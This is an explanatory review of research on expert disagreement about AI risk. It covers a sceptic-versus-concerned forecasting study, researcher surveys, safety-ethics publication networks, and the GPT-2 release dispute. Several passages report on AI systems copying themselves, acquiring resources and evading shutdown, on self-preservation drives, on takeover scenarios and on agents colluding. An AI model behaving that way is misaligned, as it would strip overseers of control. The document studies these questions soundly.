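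By the end, the sceptics' median forecast of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. The debate accounts for little of even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. The sceptics' mean forecast fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, while their median rose. The study also had no comparison group that followed the news for two months without debating, so it cannot show how much the arguments contributed.

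### Understanding without agreement

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. The groups might not have engaged with each other's arguments, or they might differ in their expectations for the years to 2030, their long-term expectations, or their views of the world well beyond AI.

To test the first explanation, the researchers asked everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side. The two groups' answers mostly matched. Concerned participants correctly reported that the sceptics thought extinction would take many unlikely steps, killing everybody is very hard, and the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The sceptics correctly reported that the concerned group worried about the speed of progress, commercial incentives to be careless, and the difficulty of alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend).

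The sceptics' account of the concerned group's case left out an important argument, the first on that group's own list, that *survival* requires many things to go right. A commenter pointed this out on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. The argument mirrors the sceptics' own main argument, as a concerned participant with the alias Teshi had explained during the project. A sceptic lists the steps that lead to extinction, multiplies their probabilities and gets a low number. A concerned person does the same with the steps that lead to survival. If each list had four independent steps with a probability of 50%, the sceptic would put the chance of extinction at about 6%, and the concerned person would put the chance of survival at about 6%. Both multiply correctly, but they differ over which outcome to expect if nothing special happens.

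Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding as an explanation for the disagreement "moderate" in their report's summary and "strong" in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, since they concede that understanding an argument may go deeper than being able to summarise it. Some participants still complained that the other group had misunderstood them. But the sceptics had clearly heard the case for concern and remained unpersuaded.

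### How much one answer could change

The participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers might change a person's forecast for 2100. The organisers selected 33 for quick forecasts of about ten minutes each, and four for forecasts of about an hour. Nearly all of the 33 were due to be settled by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would think a catastrophe was if that event happened.

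The study scored each crux by its "value of information", the amount that a person could expect to learn from the answer. Let *U* be an existential catastrophe caused by AI and *C* the event in the crux. Entropy measures a person's uncertainty about something to which she gives the probability *p*:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

It is zero if she is certain and highest if *p* is 50%. The value of information is the amount by which the answer would reduce her entropy on average:

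VOI = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U|C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U|not C))].

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her forecast of catastrophe will rise to 28% if it does and fall to 15.7% if it doesn't. With logarithms to base 10, the entropy of her forecast, which measures her uncertainty, is 0.2173 now and would average 0.2128 once she knew the answer. The difference of 0.0045 is about 2% of the maximum, which is what she would learn if an oracle told her whether the catastrophe was coming. That was a good score by the study's standards. The median for each participant's own best question was still only 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics.

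A question can be informative to both sides without bringing them together, so a separate score measured how much closer two people would be once they knew the answer. The best question on this score was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. It came top for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The middle pair on this question were Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, who was concerned (both names are aliases):

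| | Blake's forecast of catastrophe | Yael's forecast | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake put the chance that evaluators would find these abilities at 15%, and Yael put it at 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than at present. On the study's logarithmic measure of disagreement, learning the answer would remove 5.35% of the disagreement on average.

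So the best question the participants found would leave about 95% of the disagreement in place. One reason, shown in the table, is that Blake and Yael would move further apart if evaluators found the abilities, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would. They would move closer only if evaluators found nothing, which is more likely and would make Yael a little less worried. The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake to evaluators finding the abilities, raising her forecast from 0.1% to 1%, but she gave that result only a 1% chance.

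Low forecasts also leave little room for expected change. Someone at 0.1% cannot give more than a 10% chance to an event that would raise her forecast to 1% without contradicting herself, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. Participants also considered each question separately. The 5% figure is therefore an average over the futures they thought likely, and their opinions might move much further if several alarming events happened together.

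People who agree on a question in advance may still argue about the answer. James, a sceptic, warned that models might have the three abilities only in a very weak form. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong objected that one criterion for judging the question was much harder for a model to meet than the others. Some concerned participants said that a positive finding would make them *less* worried, because it would mean that evaluators could catch the danger early. The question remains open until 31 December 2030.

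The two groups also trusted different people. The sceptics would learn most from whether superforecasters had become more worried about AI by 2030, and the concerned group from whether at least three of five named alignment researchers had halved their estimates of the risk. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not change their forecasts at all if those researchers had halved their estimates. This looks like the mistrust in O'Connor and Weatherall's model, where agents discount evidence from those who disagree with them.

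Only a few of the questions concerned rules of practice. The median concerned participant thought there was an 80% chance that by 2030 the US government would require AI systems to be tested before deployment, and the median sceptic thought there was a 10% chance, but learning whether this had happened would not change either's forecast of catastrophe. An enforced international pause of at least six months would lower the median forecast of catastrophe to 9% in the concerned group and from 0.10% to 0.09% among the sceptics. These figures do not measure how well testing or a pause would work. Most participants seem to have considered everything else that would be likely if the event occurred, and a government might impose a rule because AI had become more dangerous.

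It is also unclear whether people can predict how they will change their minds. The organisers asked participants twice how their forecasts of catastrophe would change if AI killed growing numbers of people in a series of incidents. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant expected such incidents to raise their forecast to 37%. After about an hour, the median was a reduction to 17%. Concerned participants also tended to say that new policies would hardly affect their forecasts, but some lowered their forecasts during the study because policymakers had begun to pay attention.

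### What the two groups disagreed about

The sceptics, like the concerned group, expected AI to become powerful. Their median forecast was a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work, while the concerned group's was 88%. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, compared with 40% for the concerned group.

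Much of the dispute is therefore about speed. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. But speed and the strict definition of catastrophe don't explain the whole dispute. The concerned group saw a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100, and the sceptics saw a 1% chance.

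These forecasts reflected different ideas of what counts as good evidence. The sceptics relied on how slowly the world usually changes and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group thought past rates of change were a poor guide to something so new. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone, while the concerned group thought it was that humans would survive alongside something cleverer than themselves.

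Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum interpreted this differently. One suggested that the concerned group's long arguments may not reflect a general taste for them, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory. Another replied that such arguments are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that it is wrong too. The reply has some merit, but those records come mostly from geopolitical questions settled within two years, and nobody has shown that superforecasters, or anyone else, can forecast technology 80 years ahead.

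Most of the study's questions will not be settled until 2030, so they cannot yet show which group forecasts AI better. One question from the 2022 tournament has already been settled. Superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025, ten years earlier than the superforecasters expected and five years earlier than the experts did. But a single mathematics question is weak evidence that either group's estimates of extinction risk can be trusted.

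The study also had only 22 participants, and the organisers chose them for holding opposed views, so the results do not show how divided AI researchers are in general. The concerned participants came largely through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, and from the wider effective altruism movement, which is unusually concerned about AI risk. Other critics of AI companies might have had different cruxes.

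### Why dissent helps in the laboratory and can hurt at work

Psychologists have found clearer benefits from disagreement in small groups with a problem to solve. Many of their experiments use a "hidden profile", a problem in which each member has only part of the information, and that part favors the wrong answer. Suppose one job candidate has six strengths and another has four. All three members of a hiring committee know the weaker candidate's four strengths, but each knows only two of the stronger candidate's six, with no overlap. Everyone arrives preferring the weaker candidate, and the committee will find its mistake only if the members pool what they know.

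Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave three-person groups a problem of this kind in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006). Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups whose members disagreed did better, partly because they discussed the candidates more intensively. They did better even when nobody had initially favoured the best candidate, and better still when someone had.

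Dissent seems to help a group more when the dissenter is sincere. In *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared people who held a minority view with people told to argue for one. The sincere dissenters prompted the rest of the group to produce more and better solutions. An AI company that appoints an employee to argue against a release may therefore gain less than one that listens to an employee who opposes it.

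Studies of real teams are less encouraging. *Task Versus Relationship Conflict* (2003), by Carsten De Dreu and Laurie Weingart, combined the results of many such studies and found that teams with more disagreement about their work, or more personal conflict, tended to perform worse. *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict* (2012), by Frank de Wit and colleagues, analysed a larger set of studies and found no strong negative link overall between disagreement about the work and performance. The link was more favourable where such disagreement and personal conflict rarely occurred together, and where researchers measured financial results or the quality of decisions instead of general performance.

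These findings conflict less than they seem, because dissent can improve a decision and still make a team slower and less pleasant to work in. The settings and methods also differ. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues decided which groups would disagree, and they knew the right answer. Researchers who study working teams usually ask members how much conflict they have noticed, and a team may quarrel because it is failing. Colleagues also have jobs and reputations to protect, and their disagreements can turn personal, whereas laboratory volunteers can go home after an hour.

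The hidden-profile experiments also suggest why the debate on AI risk had so little effect. Disagreement helped the hiring groups because it brought out facts that some members lacked, and those facts pointed to a definite answer. The sceptics and the concerned group had mostly the same public evidence, and pooling it could not show them what would happen by 2100. Disputes about safety tests may be more like the hiring problem, since employees of different companies often know things about their own models that outsiders don't. But they can correct each other only if their employers let them share what they know.

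### When both sides agree on the test

Unlike the AI forecasters, scientists in other fields have carried out the experiments they agreed on. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 scholars from 13 such projects, mostly in psychology and economics. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Nobody said the results had favoured their opponent, and five complained that their opponent had not changed enough.

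Perhaps the scholars who lost did not reply, or perhaps they didn't notice that they had lost. There is also a more innocent explanation. An arbiter who had overseen several collaborations said that the results usually showed both sides to have exaggerated, with each theory holding under some conditions. Most participants rated the work as better than their other research, and 27 of the 29 would consider another collaboration. But every respondent had completed a project or nearly done so, and Isch and colleagues heard from nobody who had given up, so failed collaborations may look quite different. (Philip Tetlock, who has long promoted the method, is also an author of the study on AI risk.)

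In a well-known example, supporters of two theories of consciousness agreed on experiments and recorded their predictions before collecting the data. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex playing a major part. Integrated information theory locates consciousness mainly in a highly interconnected region towards the back of the brain. The Cogitate Consortium, which ran the collaboration, published the results in *Nature* in 2025. The results matched some of each theory's predictions. However, the experiments did not find the sustained synchronisation at the back of the brain that integrated information theory predicted, or the general burst of prefrontal activity that workspace theory predicted when an image disappeared.

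The collaboration produced good data and exposed failed predictions on both sides, but neither camp gave up its theory. The wider field became, if anything, more hostile. After the consortium announced its early results in 2023, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience.

A test that both sides accept can fail to settle a dispute because of how they chose it. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from a separate collaboration called INTREPID, explains that every theory must make a prediction about the same experiment. A theory that does not directly address the experiment needs extra assumptions to make one, so its supporters have little confidence in the prediction and can blame the assumptions if it fails. Looking for a test that suits everyone may also lead researchers to a question that is peripheral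 to the theories. AI researchers could easily make the same mistake by choosing a benchmark that optimists and pessimists both accept but neither side thinks is decisive.

Structured debate has helped people identify where they disagree and has sometimes changed their minds, but these studies do not show that it can end a dispute between committed camps. Agreeing on a safety standard may not require ending the dispute. Nearly all the sceptics in the AI study accepted that models able to copy themselves and evade shutdown would probably be dangerous. They and the concerned group could agree now on what a developer must do if evaluators find those abilities, even while disagreeing about how likely that is. One sceptic considered both a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity "too damn high", and so thought they should bring the same policy response.

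## How divided the field is, by surveys and publication records

Surveys give a better idea than the 22-person debate on AI risk of how common each view is. The research project AI Impacts surveyed thousands of authors of machine-learning papers, and roughly 40% of them saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites that survey and looks for the beliefs behind such differences. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.)

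### What researchers believe about the risks

Field emailed 1,090 people with experience of machine learning, most of whom had published at the large NeurIPS conference, and 111 answered. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. People who expected future AIs to be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Field calls this view "AI as a controllable tool". The opposite view, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", is that advanced AIs will develop a drive for self-preservation and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

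These clusters of beliefs don't divide the respondents neatly into two camps. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements, which are consistent with each other.

Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. People who knew such ideas were more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% thought we can always turn a bad AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing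 the research than from disagreeing with it.

The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so that knowledge accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about its dangers. The safety researchers in the sample were well read and very worried, but there seem to have been only seven of them, since their average ratings are all whole numbers divided by seven. Field also gave each respondent a short text to read, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article, and opinions hardly changed. The sceptics in the eight-week debate had likewise learned the case for concern without accepting it.

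Safety researchers disagree among themselves too. *Big Picture AI Safety*, which the research non-profit FAR.AI published in 2024, reports interviews conducted with 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted, to some degree, the story in which a misaligned AI system takes over the world. Two explicitly rejected it, and some interviewees worried more about extreme inequality or a collapse of human institutions. There was no consensus about the field's mistakes. Nine complained of too much reliance on abstract argument and eight of insularity. These counts are minimums, because the interviewer did not raise every topic with everyone. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took part, although many interviewees criticised it. Several of the complaints concerned theoretical work that experiments on language models were already replacing, so the interviews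 are best read as history.

### Is there more agreement about practices?

For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts in spring 2023 what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Most of the 51 who replied worked in such companies, universities or non-profits. On average, 85.2% agreed with each of the 50 proposed practices and 4.6% disagreed. Assessing risks before deployment, testing for dangerous capabilities and commissioning outside audits each had 98% support.

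Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts in AGI safety and governance, who probably favor safety practices more than most AI researchers do. Agreeing with a survey statement also commits them to nothing. Opposition was small, but it was greatest for practices that could slow a company down or expose it to its rivals: 16.2% opposed avoiding sudden jumps in capability, and 15.4% opposed scrutiny by other laboratories. Company employees rated the practices higher than academics did, averaging 1.54 against 1.16 on a scale from −2 to 2, perhaps because their employers already followed them. The survey took place before any of the largest companies had published a safety framework, so it didn't measure experts' views of the rules companies later wrote.

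Field and Schuett surveyed different kinds of people, so their percentages are not directly comparable. But within Field's survey, respondents agreed more on some questions than on others. Only 17% thought safety work often slows progress and wastes time. They were much more divided on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, and on whether to build AGI soon, later or never. So researchers seem to agree more on practices than on theories of risk, as long as the practice is fairly inexpensive and described in fairly general terms. Almost everyone can support testing for dangerous capabilities while disagreeing about which test to use and what result should stop a release.

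For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Researchers from every discipline wanted more evidence of how AI affects people, but they disagreed about which ways of studying people produce valid evidence. Technical researchers tended to value research with human subjects less and collaborated less across disciplines. Bo and colleagues attribute the differences largely to incompatible ideas of evidence and to unfamiliarity with the methods. They recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, so the field may be more divided than their sample.

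Broad statements of consensus need similar caution. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports "a high level of expert agreement" across companies and countries. That agreement is about what to study and commits no company to act. The document adds that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recommends a survey of American and Chinese experts on the main risks and the best remedies, but predicts many contradictory answers and no clear majority. That prediction is only a guess, but it is a reminder that most respondents to the surveys above work in North America or Europe, or for Western companies.

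### Who writes papers with whom

Publication records can show whether groups work together, whatever their members say in surveys. Researchers have used them mainly to study the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. Very roughly, safety researchers study how to keep AI systems, including ones far more capable than today's, reliable and under control, while ethics researchers study bias, privacy, accountability and other problems with systems already in use.

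Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed the papers of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 in several steps:

1. They searched 102,329 papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and kept those that matched at least one.
2. A language model discarded papers that were not mainly about either subject, which left 6,442.
3. They divided the number of safety terms each paper matched by the number of all the terms it matched. A score of 1 means pure safety, and 0 means pure ethics.
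4. They gave each author a score based on her papers.
5. They linked any two authors who had written a paper together, leaving out people with only one paper in the collection.

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of links join two authors of the same kind, a measure called homophily. Of the links involving a safety author, 73.5% led to another safety author, and the figure for ethics authors was 68.2%. These percentages are consistent with about 47 of every 100 links joining two safety authors, 36 joining two ethics authors and 17 joining one of each.

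Some homophily would occur by chance, so Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with versions where they shuffled the authors' labels, and with others where they rewired the links at random but kept each author's number of links the same. The real network had significantly more homophily than either. They do not give the chance level, but safety authors have about 55% of the link ends, so random links would join two authors of the same kind about 51% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²).

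The method probably exaggerates the gap between 51% and 83%. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 2,328 had mixed scores because their papers matched terms from both lists, but the breakdown of the 100 links above has no mixed category. An author with only safety papers cannot have written with an author who has only ethics papers, because their joint paper would have given at least one of them a mixed score. The 17 links between the groups must therefore involve mixed authors whom Roytburg and Miller assigned to one side. They describe the 83.1% as collaboration among people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but more than half of the authors with two or more papers do some of both.

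Writing a paper together also makes two authors look more alike. If each has two papers, one of which they wrote together, the shared paper makes up half of each author's record and pulls both scores in the same direction. Shuffling the authors' labels removes this effect from the comparison, so the chance level comes out too low. Shuffling the papers' labels and then recalculating the authors' scores would be fairer.

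Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the groups depends on very few people. In their abstract, they attribute more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of *papers*, but their results concern the 5% of *authors* with the most links. These authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between the two groups. After the labels were shuffled, the figure was still 86.4%, so most of this concentration would appear in any network where a few prolific people have many co-authors.

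Their measure of distance suggests a modest divide. Of the pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9% are within five co-authorship steps of each other, compared with 21.5% in a randomly labelled network. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors are that close, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly further from each other than from safety researchers. Within seven steps, the difference between cross-group pairs and the average for within-group pairs was no longer statistically significant.

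The choice of terms and sources also affects the results. "Testing" and "validation" are on the safety list, so an ethics paper that matches either looks partly like a safety paper. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, and conference proceedings do not contain blog posts. Two of FAR.AI's interviewees thought safety research needed more contact with academia, since much of it appears only on LessWrong and a related site, the Alignment Forum. If people who publish only there are unusually isolated, leaving them out makes the field look more united than it is.

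Even a complete map of co-authors would not show who reads whose work. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that a researcher can change her mind because of an opponent's paper without ever co-writing one with him.

### Who discusses whose work

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked for engagement in the papers themselves. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model then gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. "Engagement" measures how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields, and "integration" measures how far it combines their concerns. Counting 3 and 4 as high gives four modes:

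| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

A coexisting paper presents both fields' concerns without examining where they conflict. A bridging paper discusses the conflict and looks for common ground. A confronting paper rejects the other field's framing, for instance by arguing that fears of losing control of AI are based on assumed abilities that real systems often lack.

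Papers that don't engage with the other field outnumber those that confront it by about a hundred to one. Among the 91 papers that discuss the other field closely, bridging is more common than confrontation. Of the 32 confronting papers, 26 came from ethics. Safety researchers mentioned ethics more often than ethics researchers mentioned safety, but usually only in passing. Researchers may also be more polite in papers than elsewhere, and the study did not cover social media or the forums.

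Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scores cannot show whether an omission was deliberate. The disengagement category includes the 21% of ethics papers and 34% of safety papers that mention the other field without discussing it. It also includes papers that had no reason to mention the other field. A paper on making image recognition more reliable in fog, for example, does not need to discuss hiring algorithms. A comparison with two neighbouring fields that are not in dispute would help, because papers in those fields might leave out the other field nearly as often.

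The sizes of the small categories are also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model's scores for 272 papers, including all those it had first placed in a rare mode but only 100 it had labelled disengaged. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. These figures rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures are not an independent check. If just 2% of the papers labelled disengaged were mislabelled, about 67 more papers would belong in the other three modes, which now contain 163 in total. Disengagement would still be by far the most common mode, but the balance between bridging and confrontation could change.

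The lack of engagement between the two fields matters most where they work on the same problem. Among the papers outside the disengaged group, about three-quarters of those from each field discuss what it takes for evidence to support a claim of safety. Ethics researchers have objected that many benchmarks never clearly define what they measure. Safety researchers have found that a probe meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true may instead detect whether the sentence contains a negation. Both objections concern tests that may not measure what their users think they measure, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see developing a joint account of this problem as the largest opportunity for collaboration between the fields.

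One field's safeguard can also cause the harm that the other field studies. Some methods of reducing toxic speech, for instance, have biased language models against marginalised groups, and a team that measured only toxicity would count such a method as a success. Different methods can also expose a mistake, as in the history of explainable AI that Bo and colleagues recount. Researchers built tools to explain a model's decisions, assuming these would help people work with it. Experiments with users then showed that explanations could make people rely on the model too much and make worse decisions.

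The fields rarely engage with each other on technical work. The 91 papers that bridge the fields or confront the other side are unusually likely to discuss whose values an AI system should follow. None of them deals with making models robust against errors and attacks, a subject that about 20% of the disengaged papers address.

### Why the groups stay apart, and whether they should

Roytburg and Miller describe an objection from each side. Many ethics researchers make the "distraction argument", that attention to unlikely future catastrophes takes money and talent away from work on harms that people already suffer, especially those in marginalised groups. The "scoping argument" against ethics research is that its calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to build into a model.

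Neither objection applies to everything the other field does. Ethics researchers have developed mathematical definitions of fairness and studied how much accuracy a model loses by meeting them, work that is precise enough to engineer. Much safety research concerns misuse and errors in present systems. Adam Gleave, one of FAR.AI's interviewees, said that stopping a language model from saying toxic things is a great benchmark for alignment. The distraction argument is still plausible for research that deals only with hypothetical future systems, because a grant spent on that research can't also fund other work. But neither publication study tracked grants, so neither can show whether money moved from one field to the other.

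Groups also stay separate by policing who belongs, which sociologists call boundary-work. In AI, according to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, this includes disputes over who does "real" safety or "serious" ethics, which conferences confer status and which problems deserve funding. It becomes harmful when researchers label the other side instead of answering its arguments. A safety researcher may dismiss critics as "AI capability deniers", and an ethics researcher may assume that everyone in safety cares mainly about the distant future. Two of FAR.AI's interviewees criticised colleagues for dismissing ethics on the grounds that extinction was "infinitely more important". Another, Holly Elmore, suspected that some of the insularity was deliberate, because people wanted to work only with those who shared their views. These remarks are evidence that boundary-work happens, but not of how common it is.

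Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour bridging the safety and ethics communities, but they acknowledge that separate communities can pursue independent lines of inquiry, which a forced synthesis might dilute. Zollman's simulations of sparsely linked groups seem to support this, but his agents were all trying to answer the same question. Safety and ethics researchers mostly ask different questions, so their separation is often a division of labour. It does little harm when one group studies facial recognition and the other studies whether AI agents might collude. When both ask whether a benchmark is valid, working separately could be useful at first, but only if each group later reads what the other found. Close discussion between the groups is rare, which suggests that they do not read each other's findings often enough.

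Both studies also treat safety research as a single group, although FAR.AI's interviewees disagreed about its methods, its closeness to the big AI companies and even its main account of how a catastrophe would happen. Many disputes about standards are within that group. If two safety researchers stopped reading each other's work because they disagreed about releasing powerful models to the public, neither study would show that division.

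## Disputes over publishing research and releasing models

Individual disputes, unlike counts of papers, can show whether an objection ever changed a standard. Some of the longest disputes in AI have been about openness. AI researchers usually put their code and trained models online with their papers so that others can check the results and build on them. People worried about misuse want exceptions to this custom, while other researchers think the exceptions do more harm than good.

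### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text, but released only the smallest of four versions. In the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it withheld the others because it feared people would use large models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". OpenAI called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right.

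CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recalled that many machine-learning researchers suspected OpenAI of withholding GPT-2 as a publicity stunt, while people who work on AI policy were largely pleased. Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, argued for openness in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. He argued that doctored photographs lost most of their power once everybody knew about Photoshop, and he expected the same to happen with fake text. He also warned that if laboratories stopped sharing their models, nobody could check extraordinary claims about them. If OpenAI really thought GPT-2 dangerous, he wrote, it should commit to releasing the model by a specific date.

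Zhang also thought that GPT-2's ordinary output was much worse than the samples OpenAI had chosen to display. Alec Radford, one of the model's creators, pointed out that Zhang had linked to the wrong page of samples. Zhang added a correction, conceding that the ordinary output was much closer to the displayed stories. In this simple case, the disagreement corrected an error made by the critic.

OpenAI changed its own policy in May. It announced that it would release the larger versions in stages and began sharing the largest with selected outside researchers. Both steps partly addressed the critics' objections, but OpenAI might have taken them anyway. It had promised in February to discuss its strategy again within six months, and VentureBeat reported in the week of the announcement that OpenAI had already considered giving vetted researchers access.

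OpenAI released the largest version in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, reported monitoring forums where people organise disinformation and harassment for nine months. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but nobody writing code to do it, and concluded that threats from less skilled users were "not as immediate as we previously thought". Zhang seems to have been right about the near future. But the monitoring could not rule out misuse by governments or sophisticated criminals, and almost all of it took place before the largest version was available. OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute had also shown that extremists could train GPT-2 to write propaganda.

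By November OpenAI could no longer have kept such models from the public. Two graduate students at Brown University had published a copy of the largest GPT-2 in August, and the software company Salesforce had released a slightly larger model in September. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a study based on 42 interviews, Shevlane quotes the students' view that attackers could copy the model too easily for a staged release to work. Someone at OpenAI acknowledged to him that the copies contributed to its decision.

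Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany who had also copied GPT-2, announced that he would release his model unless somebody changed his mind. OpenAI's policy director told him about disinformation campaigns, which worried him but did not convince him. Then a researcher from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute conceded the critics' main factual point, that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but argued that AI laboratories needed to get used to being cautious before they built something dangerous. Leahy changed his mind at once and decided not to publish.

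Several companies also held back their own models. The Israeli company AI21 thought people were overemphasising the risk of fake news but followed OpenAI's timetable out of respect for colleagues. Nvidia's director of machine-learning research had called OpenAI's approach counterproductive, yet Nvidia withheld the weights of its own larger model. Shevlane's source at OpenAI said Nvidia did this to avoid bad publicity. As in Weatherall and O'Connor's conformity model, the companies agreed less than their behaviour suggested.

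Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success, because a comparable model took four to seven months to appear online. The staged release did not produce a settled rule. In 2021 *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a survey of the field, proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access, so that outside testers would not fear losing it after unflattering findings. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service before releasing the weights, but somebody leaked them 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

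OpenAI did not release GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, for download. Customers sent their text to OpenAI's computers, which let the company block particular uses. Shevlane traces this arrangement to OpenAI's commercial incentives, so it is poor evidence that the dispute over GPT-2 improved release practice.

Yann LeCun returned to the episode in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development. Amodei had worked at OpenAI in 2019 and co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement. LeCun recalled laughing at Amodei's fears then and said people should laugh now too, according to 吕 (2026) in *保安全还是保速度？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A false alarm is some evidence about the judgement of the person who raised it. But OpenAI had said in 2019 that it was unsure, and GPT-2 made errors such as describing fires burning under water. Its harmlessness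 is very weak evidence about models that can write and run their own code. LeCun's remark also doesn't address the argument that persuaded Leahy, which was never about GPT-2's own dangers.

### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 the NeurIPS conference began requiring authors to describe the possible good and bad effects of their work on society. Those with very theoretical papers could write that the question did not apply. The computer scientist Brent Hecht and colleagues had proposed such statements in 2018, because papers usually mentioned the benefits of the research and left out the risks. The organisers also introduced ethics reviews after people on Twitter attacked papers from the previous conference, including one on generating a picture of a person's face from a recording of their voice.

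Many authors disliked the new rule. Abuhamad and Rheault surveyed researchers for *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020). Some said they were already overworked or not qualified to predict social effects. One wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others valued having to think about the subject.

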